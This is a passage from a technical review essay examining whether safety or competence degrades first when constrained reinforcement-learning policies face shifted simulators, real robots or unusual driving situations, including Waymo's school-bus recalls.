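| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Under CPO, glucose was out of range for about 3.1 hours a day on the training patient and 5.6 hours a day on new patients. Glucose control worsened similarly under the other algorithms, except PCPO, which was already so poor on the training patient that it had little room to get worse.

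The decline is clear, but neither time in range nor the risk index separates task performance from safety. Suppose a patient's glucose is too low 3 per cent of the time and too high 10 per cent of the time, and the total time out of range then rises from 13 to 23 per cent. The extra 10 points could all be high glucose, which is mostly poor treatment, or all low glucose, which is an immediate danger. Time in range would be the same in both cases. The risk index would differ, but it also combines the two kinds of error into one number.

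The difference in episode length probably doesn't explain the gap. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, but time in range is a share of total time, so a longer test doesn't automatically raise or lower it. An appendix also describes the results on the training patients as seven-day results.

The comparison includes no policy trained on the new patients, so part of the decline may simply be because some of them are harder to treat. Training on a single patient is also unusually narrow. The researchers chose it to imitate a clinic with little data, but a policy trained on fifty patients might lose much less.

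The shield's results suggest that at least part of the decline was avoidable. Its glucose model uses recent readings to adjust to each patient, so it can predict the effect of a dose on someone the policy has never treated. The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points in time in range were in type 2 patients with insulin pumps, for whom CPO with the shield reached 95 per cent. For type 1 patients, CPO gained 4.7 points and PPO-Lag 8.1. For type 2 patients without pumps, CPO gained 5.2 points, PPO-Lag 4.5 and TRPO-Lag less than one. In this group, the shield also made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, which carries its own risks.

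A shield also works well only if the underlying policy is reasonable. It changes the probabilities of the actions that the policy proposes, so it could do little to improve PCPO's poor policy. A simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps, often made results worse. When glucose was very high, this shield forced a large insulin dose, which pushed glucose too low. It then forced a meal, which raised glucose again.

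### Episodes five times as long

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) changed only the episode length. A cart had to travel to the right at a steady speed while keeping the pole on top within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The policy trained on episodes of 200 steps and was perfectly safe in the original environment. In episodes of 1,000 steps, it still travelled well, but its probability of being safe was "essentially zero".

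Longer exposure to the same small risk cannot explain such a collapse. Bastani estimated safety from 100 episodes. If these had 200 steps each, the policy took 20,000 steps without a violation, so a constant risk per step could hardly have been above 0.00015. At that rate, the chance of a violation within 1,000 steps would be at most

$$1-(1-0.00015)^{1000}\approx 14\%.$$

The policy must have behaved differently later in the episode, presumably because the cart and pole gradually reached positions and speeds that did not occur in training.

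The size of the collapse is uncertain. Bastani defines the safety probability as the share of visited states that are safe. If the first 200 of 1,000 steps are as safe as before, that share can't fall below a fifth. A value near zero makes more sense as the share of episodes without a violation.

This is the clearest example of an agent that stays competent and becomes unsafe, but three features of the experiment weaken its support for the thesis. Return was the distance travelled, and a longer episode gives the cart more time to travel. Keeping the pole up counted only towards safety, so an operator who wanted the pole kept upright would say the cart had failed at its task too. Most importantly, Bastani trained the policy only to do the task, with no cost budget. Its early safety was a by-product of good driving, so the experiment doesn't show how a trained constraint would have fared.

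A separate shield enforced safety. Before each step, the shield simulates the policy's proposed action and checks whether a backup policy could then safely return the pole to a stable position within 100 steps. If it could, the cart takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. With the shield, the cart was always safe in both short and long episodes, but in the short ones it travelled less far than it did without the shield.

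The proof that the shield works assumes that the shield's simulation is exact. Lengthening an episode doesn't change the laws of motion, so the assumption still held in the test. It would no longer hold if the cart's wheels began to slip, unless someone updated the simulation.

### More traffic in the same space

Safety can also decline because there are more things to hit. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained groups of three simulated vehicles or drones to reach their goals without colliding. They then put up to 21 agents or obstacles into a space of the same size. As the number of agents grew, every existing learned method in the comparison failed to stay safe, including one that trains with a Lagrange multiplier.

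Some loss of safety was inevitable because an agent has two others to avoid in a group of three and twenty in a group of 21. If it has a 1 per cent chance of hitting each of them, its chance of avoiding all collisions falls from 98 to 82 per cent even though it drives exactly as before. A fair test would divide the number of collisions by the number of close encounters.

Guo and colleagues count an agent as successful only if it reaches its goal and stays safe throughout, so an agent that bumps into another and then reaches its goal fails on both success and safety. When both rates fall, nobody can tell from them whether the agents became worse at reaching their goals or reached them unsafely. Reaching the goal unsafely is the outcome that matters most to the thesis.

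Their own method stayed almost perfectly safe in the larger groups and kept a high success rate. It divides the work between a learned planner, which chooses a nearby point to aim for, and a fixed controller, which keeps the agent at a safe distance from its neighbours. That distance is

$$r + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where *r* is the safety radius, *d*<sub>0</sub> a small extra margin, *v* the speed at which the two are approaching each other and *a* their braking capacity. If they approach at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second every second, the last term adds half a metre. The controller then removes from the planned movement whatever would break this distance.

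None of this is learned, so training with three agents cannot overfit it to groups of three. But the controller's safety proof holds only if an agent never faces more binding constraints at once than it has control inputs. A vehicle moving in a plane has two control inputs, and in a crowd, three neighbours may constrain it at once. The controller also accounts for only the nearest neighbours. The good results in crowded spaces are therefore partly empirical and go beyond what the proof covers.

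Another comparison, which involves no shift, shows how a fixed safety rule affects the four outcomes. When the researchers replaced the learned planner with a simple one that headed straight for the goal, the controller kept 97.6 per cent of agents safe in one task, but only 49.2 per cent succeeded. Nearly half were safe but incompetent, often because they got stuck. In a drone task, the figures were 99.6 and 42.9 per cent. With the learned planner, 87 per cent succeeded in the first task and 94 per cent in the second. When engineers build in safety but the agent has to learn competence, the agent is more likely to lack competence than safety.

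### Hidden changes in physics

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained two simple robots to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. The robots could not observe the settings for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, which took random values between 0.3 and 1.7 in each training episode. The test used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles.

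The six existing algorithms in the comparison had a cost limit of zero and received the true values of the hidden settings. CPO and Saute, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, kept costs low but sacrificed return. The other four varied widely from run to run and did not balance return and cost consistently. Receiving the true settings was evidently not enough for policies that had never trained under the new physics.

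CPO and Saute often produced policies that were safe but earned low return even in training, before the simulator changed. Their low return after the change is therefore not good evidence that competence fails under shift while safety holds, as opponents of the thesis predict.

The researchers changed the physics and the number of obstacles together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

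The paper's own method had to infer the hidden settings from the robot's recent movements. It kept costs low and return competitive in all the tasks, helped by training that discouraged risky actions and a shield that filtered them during use. When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions and predicts where each would lead. It then requires a safety margin that widens if its recent predictions have been poor. If no action passes, it takes the one that looks least dangerous. The robots needed these checks in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task.

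The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. The long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\varepsilon(1-\delta),$$

where δ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than its margin and ε̄ is the share of steps in which no action passes the check. The researchers aimed for a δ of 2 per cent. Even if a safe action is always available, this permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If none passes the check in 5 per cent of steps, it permits 69. The guarantee also assumes that the predictions keep to their error rate in the new conditions, and a sudden change could break that assumption before the margin has time to widen.

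### When return fell and safety held

None of these five papers clearly shows a change of simulator cutting an agent's return while its learned constraint held. The closest examples come from other papers. In Knight and Achiam's hallway, a wheeled robot trained among walls had lower return and lower cost among people than a robot trained among people. One of the sensor attacks by Liu and colleagues cut return without raising cost much.

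This is partly because most of these agents keep moving when conditions change. An agent that moves badly tends to hit things, so a large loss of skill also makes it less safe.

The choice of experiments may also explain some of it. All five papers present a method for keeping agents safe. A change that left ordinary agents safe could not show that such a method improves safety, so the researchers had a reason to look for changes that break safety. The number of unsafe results in these papers is therefore a poor guide to how often safety fails after an arbitrary change.

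The table sorts the results by outcome.

| Study and agents | Task performance after the change | Safety after the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues, ordinary constraint | Return fell, to an average of 599–673 out of 1,000 | Overshoot rose, to an average of 0.18–0.19 per step | Unsafe, with competence depending on the pass mark |
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes, seven algorithms | Time in range fell by 8–13 points | Risk index rose by 1.6–2.8 | Worse on both, but the measures overlap |
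| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes, PCPO | Time in range stayed below 40% | Risk index stayed near 20 | Incompetent and unsafe throughout |
| Bastani, no shield | Still travelled well | Fell from perfect to almost zero | Competent but unsafe |
| Bastani, with shield | Kept moving, with some loss of distance in short episodes | Stayed perfect | Safe, at some cost in performance |
| Guo and colleagues, existing learned methods | Unclear, because success requires safety | Fell as groups grew | Unsafe, competence unknown |
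| Guo and colleagues, fixed safety controller | Success stayed high | Stayed almost perfect | Mostly competent and safe |
| Kwon and colleagues, robots, CPO and Saute | Low return, often low before the change | Cost stayed low | Safe but not very competent, often from the start |
| Kwon and colleagues, robots, other existing algorithms | Varied widely | Varied widely | No consistent outcome |
| Kwon and colleagues, robots, adaptive shield and safer training | Return stayed competitive | Cost stayed low | Mostly competent and safe |

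## What happens when constrained policies move from simulators to real robots

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways, including some that nobody has measured. Few researchers have trained a policy under a cost budget, moved it to a real robot and measured both return and cost there. The clearest results come from As and colleagues, who tested their method, SPiDR, on a small race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both robots.

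### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

SPiDR rests on a lemma that limits how much a policy's cost can rise when it leaves the simulator. If ξ stands for one setting of the simulator, such as a particular mass and friction, then

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which ordinary domain randomization keeps within the budget. *D*<sub>ξ</sub> is the mismatch, the average distance between the simulator's next states and the real ones when they are paired as closely as possible. *L* is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance, and γ is the discount factor. The mismatch is averaged over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator, so errors in places the robot never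 goes don't increase it.

Suppose the delivery robot averages 0.1 contacts in simulation and γ is 0.99. Suppose also that each centimetre out of place adds at most 0.02 to its expected future contacts, and that the mismatch averages 0.05 cm per step. The second term is then 99 × 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.1, so the real robot averages at most about 0.2 contacts, which is the budget. With twice the mismatch, the limit rises to about 0.3 and no longer guarantees that the robot stays within the budget.

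The same proof bounds the loss of return, with *L* replaced by the sensitivity of future reward, because no step assumes that cost is harmful. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect safety to degrade more than return. Safety is more exposed only if cost is more sensitive to small errors or starts closer to its threshold.

Rabiei and colleagues derive a bound with a similar symmetry for systems such as drones. Their policy trains on a simplified model in which the drone takes up any commanded tilt at once. In the full model, a separate controller has to bring the drone to that tilt. If the trained policy meets its safety constraint in the simplified model, with a permitted violation probability of δ, then the full system stays safe throughout a flight with probability at least

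$$1-\delta-\frac{L_x}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here *e*<sub>0</sub> is the initial error in tilt, α is the share of the error that remains after each step, *D* limits the total change in commands, β is the error added per unit of change, and *L*<sub>x</sub> measures how strongly tilt errors affect the drone's motion. With δ = 0.05, *L*<sub>x</sub> = 0.01, α = 0.8 and *e*<sub>0</sub> + β*D* = 2, the guarantee is 85 per cent. A slower controller with α = 0.9 reduces it to 75 per cent. Rabiei and colleagues had found earlier that better tracking also limits the loss of return.

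A small mismatch can still make a policy exceed its cost budget. In an example from As and colleagues, an agent chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one. It then stays forever in either a state that brings one unit of reward and one unit of cost at every step, or a state that brings neither. Suppose the bold action leads to the costly state 55 per cent of the time in every simulator, and the cautious one 50 per cent, but both figures are five percentage points higher in reality. If the budget permits 55 per cent, training selects the bold action, which then exceeds the budget in reality. The agent's return also rises, because the reward comes in the same state as the cost. Training on more of these simulators would not help, because they all have the same error.

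### A penalty where simulators disagree

Engineers can't calculate the mismatch before they use the robot, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement among simulators. At every training step, it tries the robot's action in *n* additional simulators with different settings and measures how much their predicted next states vary. It then trains the policy with a higher cost,

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

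where *j* runs over the parts of the state, such as position and speed, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The budget stays the same. For example, if a route close to a shelf has a simulated cost of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.15, its total of 0.25 exceeds a budget of 0.2. A wider route with a cost of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.03 is acceptable.

If the penalty is always at least as large as the mismatch term in the lemma, the policy will meet its budget on the real robot. But disagreement measures the mismatch well only if the real robot resembles the simulated ones. The bound that As and colleagues give on the mismatch includes a term for the distance between the real robot and the average simulator, which adding more simulators cannot reduce. In their conference slides, they describe disagreement more modestly as "a good heuristic".

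They also used the real robots to choose κ. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe if the initial κ is large enough, but a policy chosen this way is not strictly zero-shot transfer, because it was selected using real measurements.

A fair comparison should include a similar adjustment to ordinary training. On the race car, As and colleagues tried lowering the budget in simulation, once to 7.5 and once to zero. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the original budget. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met it. A safety margin therefore helps, as expected from the argument about tight budgets, but a uniform one may be hard to achieve. It also requires as much caution where the simulator is accurate as where it is not.

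### On the track and on four legs

The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy whenever it was inside an obstacle's radius, plus one unit for every step outside the permitted area. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forwards, backwards or sideways and to turn. Its cost was one unit for each step in which any joint was near the end of its range. Extreme joint positions can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the robot.

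As and colleagues trained policies from five random starting points, then ran each car policy five times and each quadruped policy ten times on the real machine.

| Robot and training method | Task on the real robot | Trained limit on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Car, domain randomization | Often overshot the goal and earned less than with SPiDR | Broken, with 6.2 times the cost of SPiDR |
| Car, SPiDR | Reached the goal | Kept |
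| Quadruped, domain randomization | Return fell about as much as with SPiDR | Broken, with 26.1 times the cost of SPiDR |
| Quadruped, SPiDR | Completed every trial without falling | Kept |
| Quadruped, RAMU | Completed 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest | Not reported |

The quadruped trained with domain randomization is the closest match to the thesis. It committed more safety violations than the SPiDR robot, though their returns fell by a similar amount. The same contrast in safety appeared when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, a different learning algorithm. However, the experiment compares two training methods and does not establish that either robot lost more safety than competence on a common scale.

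The ratios in the table are also relative to SPiDR's cost, not the budget. If SPiDR used only half the budget on the quadruped, the 26-fold ratio means that domain randomization's cost was 13 times the budget.

On the car, safety and competence failed together because the policies trained with domain randomization drove so fast that they broke the cost limit and missed the goal. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly, which made them safer and better at the task. Caution increased return here, although it usually reduces it.

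RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, failed in a different way. It trains in a single simulator setting and makes pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost. It performed about as well as SPiDR on several simulated benchmarks, but the real quadruped fell in nearly nine out of ten trials. Falling is a failure of competence and, for a walking robot, also of active safety. As and colleagues suspect the cause was the lack of domain randomization, but they also used RAMU's default settings without tuning them for the robot.

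If they are right, domain randomization helped the robot keep walking in the real world but did not help it stay within its joint limit. Both results are compatible with the lemma, because the joint limit may have had less slack than the ability to walk.

### What so few trials can show

A few trials can be enough to detect a large difference between two methods. Suppose all five policies from domain randomization exceeded the budget and all five from SPiDR stayed within it. If the methods were equally safe, this split would occur by chance only once in 252 cases.

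The trials are much weaker evidence that a robot is safe. Ten trials with each of five policies make 50 runs. If SPiDR's quadruped fell in 1 per cent of runs, it would still have a 60 per cent chance of completing all 50 without a fall. Even if the runs were independent, 50 runs without a fall would be compatible with a true fall rate of almost 6 per cent. They were probably not independent, because the researchers gave every policy the same sequences of commands. The car also started each run from roughly the same place, and its goal and obstacles never moved.

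More runs on the same machines would reduce these errors, but they would not show how often safety fails before competence when policies leave the simulator. Each robot-simulator pair counts as one case for that question, and As and colleagues tested two. One fits the pattern of competent but unsafe behaviour, while both competence and safety suffered in the other.

### How closely the limits track harm

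As and colleagues imposed a cost whenever one of the quadruped's joints passed 75 per cent of its maximum or minimum angle, well inside the range it could reach. They chose joint positions because the real robot can measure them accurately. The resulting cost is reliable but only loosely related to damage. A robot could spend a tenth of its time just beyond the limit without harm, or break a leg in a single violent movement that incurs a cost of one.

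A constraint cost 26 times as high is therefore unlikely to mean 26 times the damage. The joint limit is more like a painted line on a warehouse floor, which a robot can cross without harm. The result shows that a real robot can violate a limit it was trained to respect even when it keeps most of its walking skill. It does not support the stronger claim that safety is hard to transfer specifically because it is safety.

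The car's cost is a better measure of harm, because a fast collision costs more than a gentle touch. But the total doesn't show what went wrong. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car that hit the same obstacles at 2.5 times the speed would have about 6.2 times the cost. The same increase could come from a car that spent 6.2 times as long in contact at the original speed, or from one that often left the permitted area without hitting anything. Each of these problems would need a different fix, so it would help engineers if a study listed contacts, speeds and departures separately.

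### Other work on real robots

Several other projects have put constrained or protected policies on real robots, but most do not compare the move's effect on return with its effect on cost. As and colleagues describe two projects with aims close to their own. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, by Hsu and colleagues (2023), adds a stage of training in a more accurate simulator before the robot enters the real world. SafeAPT, by Kaushik and colleagues (2022), trains a collection of policies in simulation and uses real data to search for one that is both safe and effective. Both have strong results on real robots, but they adapt the policy before or during deployment, so they provide less evidence about what happens to a policy transferred unchanged.

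In work on legged robots, Kim and colleagues (2024) and Lee and colleagues (2023) combined cost limits with domain randomization, as SPiDR does. According to As and colleagues, both groups used the limits mainly to shape the style of the robot's gait, judged the results largely by eye, and checked in simulation whether the policies met the limits. Good walking in these studies therefore doesn't show whether the robot stayed within its limits in the real world.

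Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) provides a more informative measurement. As the robot learned to walk, a recovery policy took over when the robot came close to a state from which it might fall. The researchers recorded both the robot's reward and how often the recovery policy took over. Takeovers are more common than falls, so a short trial is more likely to reveal a change in them. However, a takeover is a warning sign rather than harm in itself, and the robot was learning in the real world, so the figures describe learning rather than transfer from simulation.

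Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, started with a cautious policy from a simulator and let a real race car improve on it. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost the cautious policy would incur after that action. If the total is below the budget, the car takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10, for example, a car that has incurred 4 units may take an action with a forecast of 5 but not one with a forecast of 7.

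The method also trains the new policy in a learned model of the car, where each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives credit only for the reward the cautious policy is expected to earn from that point. This favors faster routes that don't trigger a takeover.

Across five training runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the return of the cautious policy from the simulator. That policy had therefore been safe on the real car but had achieved only about half the possible return. This resembles the outcome that opponents of the thesis expect, but the policy was cautious by design, so its low return may not have resulted from the move to the real car. The guarantee that the car stays safe while learning also depends on the cautious policy being safe on the real car, which was in doubt for policies trained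 with domain randomization.

### Which results reach publication

As with the simulator studies, papers that propose a safety method need an existing method that fails on safety, so the published record can overstate how often existing methods fail. Suppose ten laboratories each test a different robot, and ordinary training violates the safety constraint on three of them. Those three laboratories have a reason to publish a paper on safety, while the other seven may publish nothing about it. Ordinary training would then have failed in every published case, but in only 30 per cent of the tests.

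Researchers may also spend more time tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. The failures in the SPiDR trials are still real despite these caveats.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers who want to show that a robot can walk, climb or grasp have little reason to measure how often it exceeds a joint limit or touches something it should avoid. If the robot does either while completing its task, their paper will count the attempt as a success. Competent but unsafe behaviour may therefore be overrepresented in papers about safety and unreported in papers about skill.

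Researchers could reduce both biases by taking policies that already work in simulation, choosing the robots and tasks in advance, and publishing every result for both return and cost.

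## What unusual driving situations show about competence and safety

Driving has separate measures of competence (how far a car gets along its route) and safety (how often it collides or breaks a traffic rule). Driverless taxis travel much farther than any laboratory robot, and regulators publish some of the taxis' failures. But these taxis test the thesis less directly than the race car and the four-legged robot did, because a driverless taxi isn't simply an agent trained under a cost budget.

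Engineers use the term "long tail" for unusual road situations, such as a crashed lorry across two lanes or a horse on a slip road. Each is rare in training data and has little effect on average performance, but a thousand of them, each taking up 0.01 per cent of driving time, add up to a tenth of it.

### Roads unlike the training town

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained programs to imitate the autopilot of the CARLA simulator in one town. They then tested the programs on kinds of road that the town didn't have, including hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles. Two earlier programs had succeeded on almost every route in a standard test that moved them from the same training town to a second one. At the roundabouts, one of them succeeded in 8 per cent of runs and the other in 20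 per cent.

A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction, so these success rates don't distinguish cars that got lost from cars that broke the rules. The infraction rates don't resolve this either. On the unusual turns, a program called LbC never succeeded and committed 5.8 infractions per kilometre. One of the new programs succeeded in 84 per cent of runs but committed 7.9 per kilometre. LbC also drove about twice as far per run, 208 metres compared with 102, perhaps because it missed its turns and kept going. It therefore committed about 1.2 infractions per run, compared with 0.8 for the new program. LbC looks safer per kilometre but more dangerous per run, and the margins of error are wide enough to leave both comparisons in doubt.

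The new programs used several models trained on the same recorded drives. Each model estimated how likely the autopilot would have been to take a proposed path. The most cautious version scored each path by its lowest estimate and chose the path with the highest score. It succeeded in 42 per cent of roundabout runs. Disagreement among the models was also a useful warning sign four seconds before crashes, although similar disagreement did not reveal the slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's experiment. Another version handed control to an expert driver when disagreement was high and learned from the expert's driving.

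### Lane changes and accident sites

A later benchmark, interPlan, makes it easier to see what failed. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built it by adding rare complications to recorded traffic from the nuPlan simulator. It has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. Some have a construction zone, an accident or pedestrians stepping into the road. Others require the car to get past a parked vehicle or change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. None of the eight existing planners they tested had trained on these scenes. The best of them, PDM-Closed, had scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary traffic but only 42 on interPlan.

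That overall score is zero for a scene if the car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle, so it mixes safety with competence. The lane-change scenes have separate figures.

| Planner | Type | Reached the goal lane | Stayed on the drivable road | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 30% | 30% | 47% |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 17% | 73% | 67% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 30% | 30% | 87% |
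| PDM-Open | Learned | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| DTPP | Learned | 33% | 60% | 93% |
| IDM | Rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Every planner avoided collisions more often than it reached the goal lane. This doesn't show that competence fails first, because IDM and PDM-Closed can only follow the lane they are in and so never had the ability to change lanes. The paper also has no matching figures for ordinary traffic, so the table shows how badly each planner did but not how much its performance dropped.

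A planner's perfect safety record can depend on not attempting the task. IDM, a lane-following planner, avoided collisions in every scene but succeeded in none. Adding a rule for changing lanes (IDM+MOBIL) raised its success rate to 52 per cent and lowered its share of collision-free scenes to 80 per cent. Hallgarten and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let a small language model, Llama-7B, choose manoeuvres for PDM-Closed to carry out. The combination reached the goal lane in 43 per cent of scenes and avoided collisions in 87 per cent.

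Skill in ordinary traffic did not guarantee safety around pedestrians either. PDM-Closed outscored IDM 92 to 77 in ordinary traffic, but trailed it 48 to 66 when people stepped into the road. It looked only two seconds ahead, and in two scenes a collision was already unavoidable before it took the pedestrian into account. In another, it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

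Newer tests cover rarer events. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released *WOD-E2E* (2025), which contains 4,021 recorded driving segments, about 12 hours in total. Each shows a kind of situation that makes up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. A program proposes a path for each segment and is scored using human raters' preferences. The test is open-loop, so no car follows the path and no other driver reacts to it. It can reveal poor judgement, but it doesn't measure how far the car would have got or whether it would have hit anything.

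Closed-loop tests carry out each decision and let the scene develop. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's tools to build another 80 fixed scenes from ten starting situations and eight kinds of interaction. The scenes are dangerous, but a good enough driver can avoid harm in all of them. This matters because a planner's safety can't be judged from a collision that nobody could have avoided.

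### Adding rewards to imitation

A program that only imitates human drivers sees few dangerous moments, because good drivers seldom get into them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning to imitation, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward covered only safety. For other vehicles, it was

$$\min(d-1,\;0),$$

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest one, so the program lost points only when it came within a metre. A similar term penalized driving close to the edge of the road or beyond it. Everything else about driving, including making progress, had to come from imitation.

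The researchers divided the recordings into ten-second scenes and used a classifier to pick out the hardest ones. The table shows the results for programs trained on the hardest tenth. A failure is a scene with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance the program drove as a share of the distance the human driver drove.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
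|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation inside a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining the two methods cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38 per cent compared with the better form of imitation. There was no such reduction over the full set of scenes, and the car covered about a tenth less distance. Adding a small reward for progress got the car much further with little loss of safety, so some of the lost distance was avoidable.

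The results for pure imitation fit the thesis better. When Lu and colleagues trained a planner this way on all the scenes, it failed in 4.4 per cent of scenes overall but in 9.7 per cent of the hardest. However, scenes counted as hard if a classifier predicted that another Waymo planner was likely to crash or nearly crash in them. Scenes chosen for their danger will produce more safety failures, whether or not they are unfamiliar. The researchers also report progress only for all scenes combined, so readers can't tell how much competence the cars lost in the hardest ones.

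Other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake for a car that drove more slowly than the original. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined program, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into its car, compared with 6 out of 40 for the program that imitated inside the simulator. Many of those drivers would have stopped on a real road.

### Cars that passed school buses

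In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car turned right to avoid the corner of the bus, then left across its front, and continued down its far side. Children were getting off at the time. The car steered competently through a manoeuvre that was illegal and dangerous.

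Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The features meant to keep cars out of the way had overridden the rule to wait for school buses, which protects children.

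This is a clear case of driving skill surviving while a safety rule fails, but it's an odd fit for the thesis. The distribution shift happened inside the car, in the information that one part of the software passed to another, while the buses and roads stayed the same. One kind of safety also survived, because Waymo reports that the system for detecting and avoiding people still worked and that no collisions resulted. Counting only collisions would therefore have missed at least 12 illegal passes, the number for which Waymo received citations.

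Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It considered the fix sufficient and, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports, refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Austin's school district had by then counted 19 illegal passes. Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025) reports that five of them came after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem.

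The violations continued for at least one other reason. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The software had behaved cautiously until a person overrode it. An agent in a CMDP has no remote worker to consult, so an incident like this can't show how well a trained constraint generalizes.

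In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total number of incidents is hidden in the public record, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

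The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose the count covers nine weeks before the fix and eighteen weeks after it. A constant rate would put two thirds of the incidents in the later period. If the true share were 55 per cent, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost two fifths. The fix didn't end the violations, but NHTSA has not published the numbers needed to tell whether it reduced them.

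A different recall in 2026 also involved skilful driving in the wrong place. NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The problem continued that autumn, when California ordered the company off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

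### Cars that stopped

The opposite failure occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights. Waymo cars could no longer drive through the dark junctions and defaulted to stopping there.

It happened again on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, but nobody reported an injury (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

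Water had already caused the other kind of failure. According to an NHTSA recall notice from earlier in 2026, Waymo's software might let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, where it could lose control. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. The same hazard can therefore make a car keep going when it should stop, or stop and be unable to continue. Which failure occurs may depend on where engineers have set the threshold for caution, as well as on how well the car's skills generalize.

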